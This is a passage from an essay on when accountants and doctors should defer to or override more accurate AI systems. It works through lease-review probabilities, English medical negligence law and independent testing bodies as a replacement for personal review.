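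The proposal has much in common with the replacement view, since the user adopts the system's answer, whatever she thinks herself, if none of the four exceptions applies. Someone who favours replacement could accept the same exceptions, because they are reasons to doubt that the system is the better judge in a particular case. The two sides would then disagree in practice mostly about how often the exceptions arise.

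### When the reviewer and the system disagree

Suppose an AI system and a human reviewer each read 1,000 leases and judge whether the tenant is bound to renew. The system is right 95% of the time, the reviewer is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 760 | 190 |
| System wrong | 40 | 10 |

They disagree on 230 leases, and the reviewer is right on 40 of those, or about 17%. If she always overrides the system, 800 of the final answers will be right, compared with 950 if she always defers. Tossing a coin whenever they disagree would give 875. In general, if the system is right with probability *s* and the reviewer with probability *r*, the chance that she is right when they disagree is

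*r*(1 − *s*) / [*r*(1 − *s*) + *s*(1 − *r*)]

which is above 50% only when *r* is greater than *s*. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, she has even less reason to override. With 30 leases on which both are wrong instead of 10, she would be right in only about 11% of disagreements.

Her opinion is still useful, because the system's answer is right 98.7% of the time when she agrees with it and 82.6% when she disagrees. A reviewer who replaced her view with the system's would be 95% confident in every answer, which is too confident for the 230 disputed leases and not confident enough for the others. The disputed leases also contain 40 of the system's 50 errors. If she sent them to a specialist who was right on 90% of them, the number of right answers would rise from 950 to 967. So on these figures, she should still prefer the system's answer to her own, but she can use their disagreements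 to decide which leases need more advice.

A supervisor may have good reason to overrule the system if she has relevant facts that it lacks. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. Someone who knows the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, however good its record.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 leases have a side letter that only the reviewer has seen. On those leases she is right 95% of the time and the system 60%. The system's overall accuracy is still 95%, because it is right on 890 of the other 900. When they disagree about a lease with a side letter, she is right about 93% of the time. If she overrides the system on those leases and defers to it on the rest, 985 of the answers will be right. Better still, she could give the system the side letters and run it again, as Lange also suggests.

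The danger is that she will think she has found a broken leg when she hasn't. If she also overrode the system on 100 ordinary leases on a vague feeling that they were special, she would lose about 21 right answers, more than half of the 35 she had gained. A sensible rule would require her to write down the fact the system is missing before she overrides it.

The evidence on whether people and AI systems do better together is mixed. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) cites a Max Planck study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of AI systems beat 85% of doctors, and groups of people and AI systems together beat either alone. But in 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. The Max Planck researchers combined the diagnoses by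 calculation, while in many of the 106 experiments people decided case by case when to follow the AI, as the reviewer has to.

### Overriding or following a system in medicine

Doctors face the same choice with more at stake, and a patient may sue them whichever way they decide. English negligence law requires a doctor to act reasonably, not to make the best choice. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. *Bolitho* (1997) added that the opinion must stand up to logical scrutiny. A doctor who overrides a more accurate system is therefore not negligent just because the system turned out to be right.

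Michael Froomkin and colleagues predicted in 2019 that once machines were demonstrably better at some kinds of diagnosis, malpractice law would require doctors to use them. Berz argues that better average performance isn't enough. A system that beats the average doctor may not beat a particular doctor, and it may do badly on patients who were rare in its training data. Doctors can also misread what good average performance means for a single result. In one of her examples, a test detects 90% of breast cancers and gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy women. If 1% of the women tested have cancer, out of 1,000 women, nine with cancer and about 89 without it will test positive, so only about 9% of those who test positive have cancer.

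Berz thinks a doctor could have a duty to follow a system's recommendation only if the system is lawful to use and suitable for the patient. A body such as NICE, which evaluates treatments and technology for the health service in England, must also have endorsed it, and the doctor must be able to understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation. A doctor who departs from the recommendation would then need to explain why. Evidence that an endorsed tool doesn't suit the patient might excuse a refusal to use it, but unease would not. This makes sense because a doctor who is usually less accurate than the system needs a fact about this patient to justify overriding it.

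Following the system can also be negligent. Berz imagines a doctor who stops investigating because an AI tool has failed to flag a brain tumour. If NICE had recommended the tool and the doctor used it as intended, relying on it would ordinarily be reasonable. It might be unreasonable if other clinical evidence pointed to a tumour, or if nobody had validated the tool for patients like this one.

Either way, the doctor should record what the system recommended and why she accepted or rejected it. In *Keefe*, a case about workplace noise, the employer had failed to take required measurements, so the court viewed the worker's evidence more favourably. Berz thinks courts could treat a hospital similarly if it failed to keep AI records it had a duty to keep. Without such a duty, a missing record may carry little weight, as it did in a case about a missing call log.

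These are proposals for applying existing law, not rulings about AI. The most doubtful condition is that the doctor must understand the recommendation. Explanations often make people more confident without helping them catch errors. Patients could also be worse off if doctors were free to ignore a thoroughly tested system because it gave no clear reasons. Berz would reply that the law can only expect a doctor to act on what she could reasonably grasp. Even so, an endorsement based on good tests seems a better reason to follow a system than an explanation the doctor can't check.

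### What could replace personal review

If the reviewer can't improve on the system's answers by reading them, her review does little to protect readers of the accounts. Independent tests could protect them better. Berz distinguishes initial regulatory approval, which mainly concerns safety and technical compliance, from NICE's evaluations of whether a product works well enough to be worth its cost. The accountancy profession could set up a body similar to NICE to test lease systems on contracts for which a panel of lawyers had already decided the correct answers. This body would also need to test whether the systems stay within their instructions, and repeat the tests when a vendor changes the model.

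Outside evaluators could do this work for one firm or one product. The standard on external experts can cover a person who evaluates the system, though not the system itself, because it lists the assessment of IT systems as an example of expert work. The manager could then apply the three tests as the board wrote them, asking whether the evaluator had tested similar systems, had enough time and access, and had any interest in the result. An evaluator whose fee depended on the product passing would have a conflict of interest.

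IESBA's staff say the standard doesn't require an accountant to hire a second expert to evaluate the first, even on a highly technical subject. This is sensible when the first expert is the evaluator, because the accountant can judge a test more easily than she can judge foreign law. She can ask how many leases the evaluator used, who decided the right answers, and whether the vendor had seen the leases beforehand.

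Other AI systems could check answers, particularly where checking is easier than answering. A second system could confirm that every statute the first one cites exists and is still in force. It could also answer all forty questions independently, much as the standard suggests having another expert redo the work. Agreement between the two would be limited evidence that an answer is right, since models often share errors, but the manager could send any leases they disagreed on to the property lawyer.

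Tests and evaluators can establish how well a system handles a kind of case, but someone still has to decide whether the case at hand is of that kind. Berz suggests that hospitals may need standing panels of doctors, data scientists, lawyers and ethicists, and that serious disagreements between a doctor and a system could go to a second doctor. In the lease review, the manager would confirm that the files were complete, ask the client about side letters and find out whether the foreign law had changed since the test.

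She would remain responsible for the result. CCAB's draft statement reminds accountants that they "cannot abdicate responsibility" for what their AI tools produce. But her sign-off would now mean that she had good evidence for relying on this system for these leases, rather than that she had judged the answers herself. That is roughly what it means now when she uses the property lawyer's opinion. If nobody could give her that evidence, the rule for human experts would bar her from using the work.
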